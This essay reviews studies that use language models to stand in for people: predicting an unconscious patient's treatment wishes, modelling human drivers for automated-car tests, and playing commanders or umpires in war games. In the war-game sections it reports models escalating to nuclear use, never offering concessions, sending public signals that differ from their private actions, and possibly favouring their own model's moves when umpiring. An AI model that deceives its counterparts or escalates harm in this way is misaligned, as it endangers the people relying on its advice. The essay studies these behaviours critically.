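Beatrice Marchegiani, an ethicist at Oxford, argues that the personalised predictor would have little use even if the technical problems were solved. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, considers Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. The argument has two halves:

- If Alice's records show what she wanted, the predictor is unnecessary. Perhaps she told a close friend a month ago that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed and attached to a machine. Her family can read that message, and will also see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was serious. Fine-tuning loses this context.
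- If her records don't show what she wanted, the predictor is unhelpful. The model will still give an answer, but it has to draw on patterns in its general training data. It might connect a taste for Chinese takeaways and horror films with refusing life support. That is a group average again, now presented as Alice's own view.

In the most realistic case, a patient's records contain conflicting views. Suppose Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that forbids withdrawing life support, and often said she agreed. Recently she has told a friend she has doubts, but she still repeats the old view to her family for fear of being judged. Marchegiani expects a model fine-tuned on her records to predict the view she stated more often. Training more heavily on her private messages wouldn't help, because both views appear in them.

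Marchegiani would replace the predictor with a retriever, a tool that searches the patient's records for relevant statements. It shows them word for word, with dates and sources, and sorts them into those for and against treatment. The family and doctors then decide. The tool exposes more private material than a predictor would, including other people's messages, and it may miss relevant statements. But unlike a predictor, which always gives an answer, it can return no results.

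Earp and colleagues published the fullest defence of the P4 a month before Marchegiani's paper, so they were answering an earlier form of the objection. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later worked on the Swiss model, had warned that a fine-tuned model could revert to the views most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues reply that this is a technical problem, and that developers can give the personal data more weight by choosing how many layers of the model to retrain and for how long. They add that a P4 could provide reasons for its prediction, such as an email in which the patient said he would never want to be kept alive if he could not communicate. They say experiments are needed to find out how well all this works.

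The reply works when the problem is that the model ignores what Alice wrote. It doesn't help when she wrote nothing relevant, because more training on her shopping and her jokes can't supply a wish that they don't contain. And, as Marchegiani points out, if the model cites an email, the family can read the email themselves. The second half of the dilemma therefore still holds for a P4 trained on whatever text a person happens to leave behind, at least as an objection to calling its answers personal. A group average may still be better than a guess by relatives who don't know what the patient would want, provided that the doctors present it as a group average.

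The weakest step is in the first half, where Marchegiani goes from claiming that the evidence exists to claiming that people can simply read it. That is true of the message to Alice's friend, but much less so of the retriever's own sample output, which lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as a sign that she might refuse life support and an email about the importance of her faith as a sign that she might want it. Neither states a wish about treatment. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* reports a similar warning from an ethics committee that digital traces don't automatically count as an expressed wish. Someone has to weigh them, and the retriever leaves this to relatives, who tend to assume that the patient wants what they would want.

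Evidence about a person can also help predict a choice without stating it. In the kidney study, a small model predicted a person's next decision fairly well from their 20 decisions about other cases. The prediction came from the person's own choices rather than a group average, so it fits neither half of the dilemma. The study also counts against Marchegiani's argument that a fine-tuned model would almost certainly do worse than one with the person's interview in its prompt, because the method trained on the person's answers did far better than prompting. However, the study didn't fine-tune a language model. It also didn't test whether a relative who read the 20 decisions could have predicted the next one as well, which would show whether a predictor adds anything to a retriever.

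This defence works only for people who answered structured questions while they were well, and such people could also have written an advance directive. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that a P4 could draft the directive for the person to correct and approve. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a version under development that learns a patient's priorities through structured scenarios. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people in four workshops tried training an AI agent to speak for them in this way. A person who reads the draft can remove a wrong prediction before anyone acts on it. S never had the chance to correct a draft, so her family could use a predictor only as one more uncertain piece of evidence.

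## Results for drivers

Cameras and sensors can record how people drive, but developers of automated cars still need models of human drivers, because a recorded driver can't react when the car under test does something new. Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026), in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, distinguish two uses for such models in safety assessment. A model can provide a standard for an automated car, which should cope at least as well as the modelled human would. It can also control the other traffic in the simulator where the car is tested.

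A driver model can serve as the standard an automated car must meet or as the simulated traffic around it, and the same error has opposite effects in these two uses. If the model drives too cautiously, cars that are as safe as most people fail to meet the standard. But a dangerous car may pass a test in simulated traffic, because the other vehicles brake and give way whenever it makes a mistake. If the model is reckless, cars that crash more often than people do can meet the standard. In traffic, the reckless model causes crashes that no car could have avoided, and developers may respond by making their car too timid for real roads.

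### Two cars and one lane

Mohammad and colleagues compared two language models with people from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, two participants in linked driving simulators saw a Y-shaped track from above and approached the point where its branches merged. They could only speed up or slow down, and neither had right of way, so they had to settle who would go first by how they drove. The 11 starting conditions varied the cars' speeds and the projected headway, meaning how far ahead one car would be at the merge point if neither changed speed. The main analysis covers the 962 human trials that ended without a collision.

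The language models were o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Two copies of the same model drove the two cars in closed loop. Every simulated second, each copy received a text giving both cars' speeds and positions, the last two seconds of driving and its previous plan. It replied with a decision to go first or yield, a short reason, and 20 acceleration values for the next four seconds. The simulator carried out the first second of each plan, then prompted both copies again. Each model drove every condition ten times, for 110 trials per model, without any training on the human data.

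To see what determined the order of merging, Mohammad and colleagues fitted

log odds (left car goes first) = β₀ + β₁h + β₂Δv

where h is the left car's projected headway in metres and Δv is its initial speed advantage in metres per second.

| | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of projected headway (β₁) | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| Effect of speed advantage (β₂) | −3.30 | −0.57 (not significant) | 2.12 |
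| Average gap at the merge point | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Trials that ended in a collision | 2.83% | 0% | 25.45% |
| Trials in which both drivers clearly changed speed | 53.0% | 94.5% | 42.7% |

Like people, o3 and Gemini were more likely to go first when headway was larger. Each extra metre roughly tripled the odds for people and o3 (e^1.11 ≈ 3) and raised them by about 65% for Gemini.

Neither model used speed as people do. For people, a speed advantage of 0.8 metres per second, the largest in the experiment, made the odds of going first about 14 times lower. This makes sense because the formula holds headway constant. If two cars would reach the merge point together, the faster one is further back, and its driver usually lets the car in front go first. The same advantage multiplied Gemini's odds by more than five, so in a simulator its cars would tend to push in from behind where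 people would yield. Mohammad and colleagues suggest that a text description may not be enough for the models to weigh both cues at once, but they don't rule out other causes, such as biases in the training data.

### How a matching average hid the crashes

Gemini's average gap was within a centimetre of the human average, but Gemini crashed nine times as often as humans did. The averages leave out trials that ended in a collision, so Gemini's covers only 82 of its 110 trials, while the human average covers more than 97% of trials. If each collision counted as a gap of zero, Gemini's average would fall to about 2.9 metres and the human average only to 3.7.

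Even that corrected average would not show how often the cars came dangerously close, because a few wide gaps can offset many narrow ones. A tester who reports an average should therefore also report the share of trials with a collision or a very small gap.

The evidence that o3 is too cautious comes mainly from its gaps, which were more than twice as wide as people's. Its lack of collisions in 110 trials adds little, because by the rule of three that result is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 2.7%, close to the human rate of 2.83%. If o3 were used to simulate traffic, it would leave so much room that a badly merging car might never get into trouble.

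The human participants crashed in one merge out of 35, more often than people do on real roads. They could not get hurt in the simulator, and they saw the road from above, an unfamiliar view. The collision rates can be compared with one another, but an assessor could not use any of them as a standard for a car on the road.

### What removing parts of the prompt showed

Mohammad and colleagues then tested seven variants of the prompt, each with one part removed. Gemini's collision rate was 25.45% with the full prompt. It fell to 14.55% without the instruction to drive like a human, and rose only to 30.91% without the instruction to avoid collisions. The largest increase, to 38.18%, came from removing either the recent history or the request to decide who goes first. Each variant had at most 110 trials, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

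The changes affected the two models differently. When o3 was no longer shown its previous plan, it began to respond to speed as people do, perhaps because it had been sticking to a plan based on headway. Without its previous plan, Gemini crashed less but drove less like people do. Developers therefore have to retest a prompt tuned for one model before using it with another.

That variant of o3 also shows how easily a driver model can pass a partial test. It met all five qualitative criteria that Mohammad and colleagues had taken from the human data, such as responding to headway and keeping acceleration steady for short stretches, and its collision rate of 2.73% was almost the same as people's. But its average gap was 10.63 metres, wider than before, and both drivers clearly changed speed in every trial, compared with about half of the human trials.

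### From one merge to a stream of traffic

Simulators need many cars, and small errors in how each one drives can add up. In a 2008 experiment by Sugiyama and colleagues, 22 people drove round a 230-metre circle at about 30 km/h, and waves of stopping and starting formed although nothing blocked the road. In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) put 22 copies of the language model GLM-4-Flash in the same situation. Each copy adjusted its target speed every half second, and similar waves appeared. Conventional driving formulas did not produce waves to a comparable degree, even with added noise, delays or differences between drivers.

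The match in traffic waves is interesting, but it doesn't show that the model drove like individual people, because waves can form for several reasons and researchers don't know exactly which small decisions start them among human drivers. The experiment also can't show how often the model would crash a car on its own, because a rule-based safety layer took over when a car got too close to the one in front.

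*REARL* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared traffic simulated using a language model with recorded traffic. The researchers grouped 741 one-minute scenes from German motorways into 15 typical scenes. Their program repeatedly compares the simulation with the most similar typical scene. If the speeds or the average spacing differ too much, a language model chooses actions for the simulated cars, using that scene as a guide.

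The speeds were somewhat closer to the recordings than those of rule-based traffic, but the spacing was still wrong by 84% on average, only slightly better than the 90% for rule-based traffic. The program didn't monitor time headway (the time a car needs to reach the position of the car in front), which rose from 7.7 to 22.9 seconds. At 100 km/h, 22.9 seconds is a gap of more than 600 metres, while drivers often learn to keep two seconds. A few distant pairs may account for much of the average, since there were only ten cars on four lanes. Bi and colleagues describe the increase as more conservative driving, but that isn't an advantage when the traffic is supposed to be realistic.

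### Rewards and demonstrations from a language model

Asking a language model for every action is also slow. Qi and Guan estimate that five minutes of simulated traffic took 10 to 15 hours to compute. Other researchers therefore use the language model only during training, to supply rewards or demonstrations for a small program that then drives by itself.

In *LLM-PPO Driver*, Mouri Zadeh Khaki and Choi tried both with GPT-4.1. They first trained a driving program by reinforcement learning on a simple simulated motorway, rewarding it for speed and for keeping to the right, and penalising it for crashing. They then recorded 200 of its drives and described each moment in words, including which lane the car was in and whether a slower car was close ahead.

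The reward method continues as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 reads the situation, the action the program took and the result, including any crash.
2. It scores the action from −1 (unsafe) to 1 (safe and efficient), and the researchers store the score in a table.
3. The program trains again. Whenever it takes an action that is in the table for that situation, it receives the motorway's own reward plus 0.3 times the stored score.

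In the demonstration method, GPT-4.1 plays the expert driver:

1. GPT-4.1 reads only the situation, without the program's action or its result.
2. It rates all five possible actions: moving left, moving right, speeding up, slowing down or carrying on.
3. The researchers store the highest-rated action as the demonstration.
4. The program trains again. It earns a bonus β for choosing the demonstrated action and loses 0.2β for choosing another. The bonus starts at 0.3 and shrinks to 0.05, so the program relies increasingly on its own experience.

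In 100 test drives through denser traffic, the original program finished 70 without a crash, the one trained with GPT-4.1's scores finished 76, and the one trained with its demonstrations finished 82. The gain of six could easily be chance, and the gain of twelve is only just larger than chance would explain. More importantly, Mouri Zadeh Khaki and Choi call the guidance human-like driving knowledge but did not compare the result with any human driving, and the other cars in the simulator followed rules. The test shows that the guidance may reduce crashes in this simulator, but it does not show that the program drives like a person.

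In an earlier study, *Human-centric Reward Optimization for Reinforcement Learning-based Automated Driving using Large Language Models* by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), the program earned a reward of 1 whenever it chose the same action as GPT-3.5, and 0 otherwise. They conclude that this makes driving more human-like, but this study too reports only simulator scores, collisions, speeds and counts of lane changes, with no human figures for comparison. By the end of training, the program agreed with GPT-3.5 about half the time, but that doesn't show how often either would agree with a person.

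*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) collected human judgements of driving. GPT-4 wrote several reward functions as short programs, and the researchers trained a driving program on each. People then watched pairs of videos lasting 30 to 40 seconds and chose the driving they preferred. The researchers kept the reward functions that produced the preferred driving, and GPT-4 used the viewers' comments to alter or combine them for the next round. These ratings are human data, but they record which driving people preferred on video, not how they drive themselves.

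*Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a test in which a person drove straight ahead in one simulator while either another person or a language model turned left across their path from a second simulator, hidden behind a curtain. This is more demanding than watching a video because the driver has to respond to the other car, but it still relies on observers' judgement, which is weak evidence of realism.

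None of these tests compares the finished program with recorded driving. Developers could easily do this by starting the program from recorded situations and comparing its speeds, gaps and braking with those of the human drivers.

### Aggressive, tired and distracted drivers

A language model can also add variety to simulated traffic, which may help developers find faults in automated cars. *LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes HDSim, a simulator that gives background drivers styles such as aggressive, cautious, drunk, tired or distracted. The language model writes a description of the driver and code that distorts the input to the ordinary driving program that controls the car. For an aggressive driver, cars ahead appear further away than they are, so the program drives closer to them. For a drunk driver, straight lane markings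 appear curved.

The driving score of InterFuser, an automated driving system, fell by 54.5% when all the other drivers were aggressive, 52.3% when they were drunk and 21.9% when they were cautious. Li and colleagues report up to 68% more failures, a figure that seems to come from the largest fall in score, 67.6% for another system. It is hard to explain why drivers who were both cautious and drunk lowered InterFuser's score by only 14.7%, less than cautious, sober drivers did. Each setting covered ten routes, each driven three times, so chance may play a large part.

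Unlike the reward studies, this one used recorded driving to check realism. Five people with two or three years' driving experience sorted 3,901 recorded trajectories into aggressive, cautious, tired and distracted driving. Li and colleagues trained standard classifiers on these labels and applied them to simulated trajectories. The F1 score, which is 100% when a classifier finds every example of a style without false alarms, was about 98% for aggressive and cautious driving, 72.7% for tired driving and 45.0% for distracted driving.

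Nobody knew which recorded drivers were tired or distracted. The five labellers had to guess from how the cars moved, so a high score means that the simulated driver matches their idea of a tired or distracted driver. Drunk driving was not checked this way, although it caused one of the largest falls in InterFuser's score. Li and colleagues also compared the distributions of speed, acceleration and direction. For tired drivers, the average accelerations were very close to the recorded ones, but the recorded drivers were again chosen because they looked tired to the labellers.

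Three crashes simulated with HDSim also matched three reports from an American crash database. This shows that such crashes can happen, but not how often, and a large database is likely to contain a match for most plausible crashes. Like simulated patients, HDSim is therefore better suited to finding faults than to estimating how often they would cause harm.

### Simulators trained on recorded driving

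Most simulators that aim for realistic traffic learn from recorded trajectories instead of text. *Sim Agents*, run by the automated-taxi company Waymo, is a widely used test of them. A simulator receives a map and one second of recorded movement, and must produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds for every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the scene. The test uses these versions to estimate how probable the recorded future is. It does this separately for features such as speed, distance to the nearest road user and distance to the road edge, then combines the results in a weighted average.

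Waymo held no formal contest in 2026 but kept its leaderboards open, according to its *Challenges* page. Among simulators trained purely by imitation, *AutoWorld* (2026) reports the highest score, 0.7865. It lists 0.7857 for *RLFTSim* (2026), which learns from recordings and then trains further to raise this score. Even a perfect simulator would score below 1, because its 32 futures would include things that the drivers might have done but didn't, so these scores don't mean that the traffic is 79% human. The merging study used different measures, so its language models can't be ranked against these simulators.

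A model with a good average score can still crash often. On a second set of recordings, *AutoWorld* had a collision rate of 8.14%, well below the next-best method's 23.91% but still far higher than in ordinary traffic. The Waymo score covers only some road users, mainly those with long enough recordings, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds a count of collisions and other abnormal events among all moving road users. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that models that predict very well can drive unsafely once they have to react, and that researchers don't agree on what makes a simulation realistic.

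The problem is worse in simpler models, as Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*. They fitted three neural networks to motorway recordings and let them drive in simulation. The network that best matched the recorded speeds, accelerations and distances crashed in 63% of cases, and the other two crashed in 45% and 49%. Three traditional rule-based models matched the recordings less well but hardly ever crashed.

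Jiang and colleagues then used each model as traffic for training an automated car. Of the networks, the one that crashed most was the best training partner, perhaps because the car learned to cope with difficult situations. Traffic that moved at random crashed even more but was a poor partner. When they repeated the study with robots that take an object from a person's hand, choosing a partner by the measure that had identified the best one on the motorway led to the worst one. The final tests used only simulated people, so it is uncertain which cars and robots would do best with real ones. But the results show that a driver model can be useful for training even if it is useless as a standard, and that a realism score isn't enough to establish whether a model is suitable for either use.

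### Half an hour of human driving

A developer with few recordings has an alternative to language models. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained a small behaviour-cloning model on 30 minutes of driving. A second program then learned by self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from the cloned model:

loss = loss from self-play + λ × difference from the cloned model

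This method resembles instructRL, but its prior comes from human driving instead of a language model. Self-play generated about 63 years of simulated experience in 15 hours on one graphics processor.

| Training | Human driving used | Collisions caused by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with a human anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with a human anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% |
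| Imitation, then fine-tuning in simulation | 52 days | 1.6% |

These rates come from tests among replays of recorded human drivers, who can't brake or swerve in response, so the tests don't show how people would react to the program. The method also needs more than thirty minutes of recorded data, because the maps, starting positions and destinations for self-play came from Waymo's recordings too. Still, for ordinary traffic it is hard to justify a language model as the only source of driving behaviour when half an hour of recordings can make such a difference. None of these studies tested whether a language model's prior would do as well as thirty minutes of recordings.

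### Where recordings are thin

The case for using a language model is strongest where recordings are scarce, as with near-crashes. A simulator trained on recordings can score well by reproducing thousands of uneventful seconds, while its behaviour just before an impact depends on very few examples. A language model's training text describes many crashes but tends to omit the timing of braking. Linked driving simulators, operated by people, can safely supply some of the missing data. The merging experiment recorded about 28 collisions between human drivers, although drivers may take more risks in a simulator.

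The Waymo test also can't show how people would drive through a type of junction that nobody has built, because it gives each simulator the map and the first second of a real scene. A language model can at least produce a plan from a description of the junction without new training. A developer can begin to check whether people would drive that way by building the junction in a driving simulator and inviting a few dozen people to use it. Regulators that accept virtual tests as evidence will want to see this kind of comparison.

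Pedestrians are missing from much of this research. The studies by Jiang, Bi and their colleagues used motorway recordings, and the merging task had only two cars. In the self-play study, the thirty minutes of demonstrations came only from the car carrying the sensors, so none were of people walking. Waymo's test includes pedestrians and cyclists but measures time to collision and red-light violations only for vehicles. A simulator could therefore do well on most of these tests even if its pedestrians stepped into the road too rarely or always stopped in time.

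## Results for commanders in war games

Nobody can record how commanders behave in a war that has not been fought, so armed forces ask people to act it out in war games. Players take the roles of commanders or political leaders in an invented conflict, and an umpire or a set of rules determines what their moves achieve. Staff colleges use war games for teaching, and governments use them to think through campaigns, weapons purchases and foreign policy. Cohen (2026) writes in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that professional designers usually care less about who wins than about how the players reached their decisions.

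War game players are mostly officers, officials, intelligence staff and academics. Suitable people are scarce, so designers can run most games only a few times. Weller, Meltschack and Schwindling, of Germany's defence planning office, write in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Wargaming in Multi-Domain Operations* that war games are short of experts and hard to scale up, and they look to language models for help. Many results are also secret. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in war games, all of them unclassified. No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, so there is no record of how commanders make decisions in one.

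In war games, people such as academics stand in for the leaders whose behaviour planners want to predict. A language model that replaces one of these players is therefore imitating a substitute rather than a real leader. Researchers can measure how much a model differs from human players by giving both the same game, but they can't measure how much the players differ from real leaders.

### One crisis, 48 human teams

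In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in a fictional crisis set in 2026, in which many small Chinese militia vessels confronted an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

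The game had two moves. In the first, each team recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and how well its crew was trained. The second move began after the president had used the weapon, regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers also randomly varied whether China then sought to escalate or to keep the status quo. Across the two moves, teams could choose from 21 actions, from diplomacy to military strikes.

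In each simulated game, a single model received the same briefing and descriptions of six players. For each move, it wrote a discussion of about 1,050 words among the players and then stated the team's choices. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now outdated, each played 80 games.

| | Experts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions chosen about as often as by the experts | | 16 of 21 | 10 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
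| Chance of an aggressive second move after an aggressive first | 94% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Chance of an aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first | 65% | 85% | 73% | 86% |

"About as often" means that the difference was not statistically significant, which is a loose standard with so few games. For an action that half the teams choose, the rates in 48 human games and 80 simulated ones could differ by almost 18 percentage points and still count as a match.

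The count also gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, but it was more likely than the two newer models to fire on Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically. A planner would care far more about errors in those choices than about an error in how often teams increase defence production, which all three models chose more often than the experts did.

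Only some of the other differences were towards greater aggression. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets. After a de-escalatory first move, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were much more likely than the experts to turn aggressive, while GPT-4 was fairly close to them.

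The simulation did better on the questions the game was designed to answer. China's posture affected the experts' responses, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no significant effect. GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave the same three results, and GPT-3.5 differed only in reacting to the crew's training. The experts' two null results might not hold in a larger human sample.

### Pacifists and sociopaths

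Lamparth and colleagues then varied the simulated players' age, gender and professional background, but none of these changes made a significant difference to any action. They also described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, and again found no significant difference in either move with any of the models.

Playing cautious and reckless adversaries the same way is a more serious failure than getting the frequency of actions wrong, because many war games are meant to find out how a particular kind of opponent would respond. If a model is always too aggressive, a planner could correct for it if human games showed by how much. But that correction would not show how a cautious adversary's decisions differ from a reckless one's.

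The players' descriptions may have had little effect on decisions because the simulated players rarely argued for what they believed. The experts argued with each other, while the simulated players made short statements, rarely disagreed and hardly responded to one another. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony", and it persisted when they told the model that the players had to reach an agreement through discussion. Using a separate model for each player might help, but the study did not test this.

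Longer discussions led to more aggressive decisions and more actions in total. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this brought the level of aggression closer to the experts' but moved the number of actions further from theirs.

GPT-3.5 also fired on Chinese vessels more often when Lamparth and colleagues added the president's priorities to the briefing, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. The model may have given more weight to the first priority, protecting American lives.

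Newer models might play pacifists and sociopaths differently, and Lamparth and colleagues expected the quality of the discussions to improve. But no later study appears to have compared newer models with these 48 teams, so the Lamparth study, which tested models from 2024 and earlier, remains the best direct evidence on how well models replace expert players.

### The same crisis, twenty answers

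Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) came closest to rerunning the game in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. To test whether a model gives the same advice when asked again, they gave a slightly modified version of the game to five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and let them answer in free text instead of choosing from a list. No humans played.

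They collected 20 answers to the same prompt and compared every pair, which makes 190 comparisons. Their inconsistency score is the average of

1 − B(aᵢ, aⱼ)

where B measures how similar two answers are in meaning, as judged by a separate language model. Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones score about 1. To find out what the values in between mean, they altered other texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave 0.08 on average, changing the word order 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They took 0.25 as the point above which two answers differ at least partly in substance.

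All five models gave answers that differed in substance. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. Turning off the randomness in the models' output does not solve the problem. Even then, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning produced different answers, and for most models these differences could be larger than those between random repeats.

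Giving different advice each time is a flaw in an adviser, but not necessarily in a substitute for human experts. Different teams of experts also give different advice, so a simulation that always produced the same answer would be wrong. Its answers should vary for the same reasons as people's do. Together, the two studies suggest that the models' answers did not, because their advice changed with a harmless rewording of the prompt, but their choices hardly changed when a pacifist replaced a sociopath. This comparison is only suggestive, since the studies used different answer formats and partly different versions of the models.

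### Models against models in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides went through the same steps:

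1. The model assesses the situation, its own abilities and the opponent's credibility.
2. It predicts the opponent's next action and states how confident it is.
3. It chooses a public signal of what it intends to do and a private action, which may differ from the signal.
4. The simulation carries out both sides' actions at the same time. Occasionally it replaces an action with a more escalatory one, to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knows.

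The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They received a description of each option in words, but not the number Payne used to rank it.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| At least tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| At least a threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
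| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model played a side 14 times, counting both sides of the game against its copy, so the 7% in the last row is a single case. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times by accident. It chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the simulation raised both to all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Claude never reached it in its 14 turns as a side, but its true rate could still be nearly one in five, by the calculation used earlier for clean merges.

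GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the game had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change.

In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a minimal one. The models de-escalated only by using less force, and the mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

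Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards. However, no people played this game, so the results show how three models act in it, not how leaders would act in a crisis. They also don't show that the models are more aggressive than human players would be. Real leaders can die in a war they start, but in this game nobody could be hurt and every match had a winner, so experts playing under the same rules might also have used nuclear weapons often. Payne accepts that such simulations are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning.

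When researchers have no human players, they can compare models with historical records. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, matches the models' eight possible actions to categories in a database of international crises. The models' choices can then be compared with what states did in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. Unlike war games, these records show what leaders did when the danger was real. But none of the crises ended in a nuclear exchange, and the models have probably read about many of them.

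### The model, the prompt or the rules

Designers need to know why a simulated leader launches a nuclear weapon before they decide what to fix. In War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the training text, which they think contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. An older study by Rivera and colleagues also suggests that training affects escalation. According to Stanford HAI's summary, all five models tested showed some escalation, and the worst was the only one not trained with human feedback.

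League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that the game's objectives matter more. They had models play Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute, in three versions of a crisis:

- In one version, both sides set their own goals. They avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations.
- In another, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons. Both sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations.
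- In the last, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

This contrasts sharply with Payne's games, in which League and Dawson put the rate of tactical nuclear use at 95%. But they ran each version of their own game only a few times, and it differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and had no set goals in the first two versions. League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered.

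A menu could encourage escalation by listing nuclear options that a player might not otherwise have considered. Abstraction may also contribute. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites J. R. Emery's hypothesis that abstract, computer-assisted games produce more escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the human suffering in war. Emery studied games from the 1950s, before language models existed, so if the hypothesis is right, the format could encourage escalation by human players as well as models.

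Prompt details that have nothing to do with the crisis can also change some models' decisions. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state on whether to strike a defenceless opponent. When an English prompt told models to reason in Japanese, the launch rate fell from 93% to 37%, and the models began to mention moral costs that the prompt had not raised. However, five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

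An experiment could separate these explanations by having three models play games with and without a set objective, and with and without a menu, which makes 12 combinations. Detecting a difference between nuclear use in 20% and 60% of games takes about 25 games per combination, or 300 in total, which is affordable with language models. Repeating the four versions of the game with people would take 100 games and almost 900 experts, assuming two teams per game, each as large as those in the study by Lamparth and colleagues. A single version would need about 220 experts, roughly as many as they recruited. A research group could therefore run one version with people to learn whether the models' rate of escalation in that version is unusual.

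### When a model is also the umpire

Language models can also replace the umpire. Umpires have argued about method since the nineteenth century. Under rigid rules, tables and dice determine the result. Under free adjudication, the umpire relies on professional judgement, and under semi-rigid rules the umpire may adjust the result from the tables. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) cites Stephen Downes-Martin's argument that the umpire is the dominant player in a war game, because everyone else has to accept the umpire's version of events.

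Epstein took 378 moves from nine games in which the players followed a script. Each move succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die reaches a target number. Epstein had two models from 2026, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each set the targets twice. The rolls stayed the same, so a move's outcome could change between the two runs only if the model set a different target.

On a second run, 3 to 6% of outcomes changed when the models were semi-rigid umpires, which could only adjust the rulebook's number, and 14 to 16% changed when they were free umpires, which set the number themselves. In a game of average length (42 moves), that is one to three reversed results with a semi-rigid umpire and about six with a free one. Replacing one model with the other added about three percentage points to the share of outcomes that changed, but nine games are too few to confirm that difference. For a designer who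 wants stable rulings, the rules given to the umpire seem to matter more than the choice of model.

Overall success rates can hide these reversals. A panel of four judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successful moves changed by only 8, so about 24 changes went one way and 16 the other. One published conclusion from the original exercise depended on 15 rulings, and every rerun changed how often that result appeared.

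Epstein measured how stable the rulings were but did not test whether they were right. The scripted players never reacted to a ruling. In a live game, one reversed result early on would change later moves, so two runs could end up much further apart than these percentages suggest.

Another risk arises if the same model plays a commander and judges the moves. Epstein cites research showing that models tend to favour their own text, so a simulated commander might get favourable rulings from its own model. The commander and umpire might also make the same mistake about, say, how quickly a port can reopen, and nobody in the game would challenge it. A designer can reduce this risk by using a different model as umpire and having a person check the rulings that the main conclusions depend on.

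### A thousand games before people play

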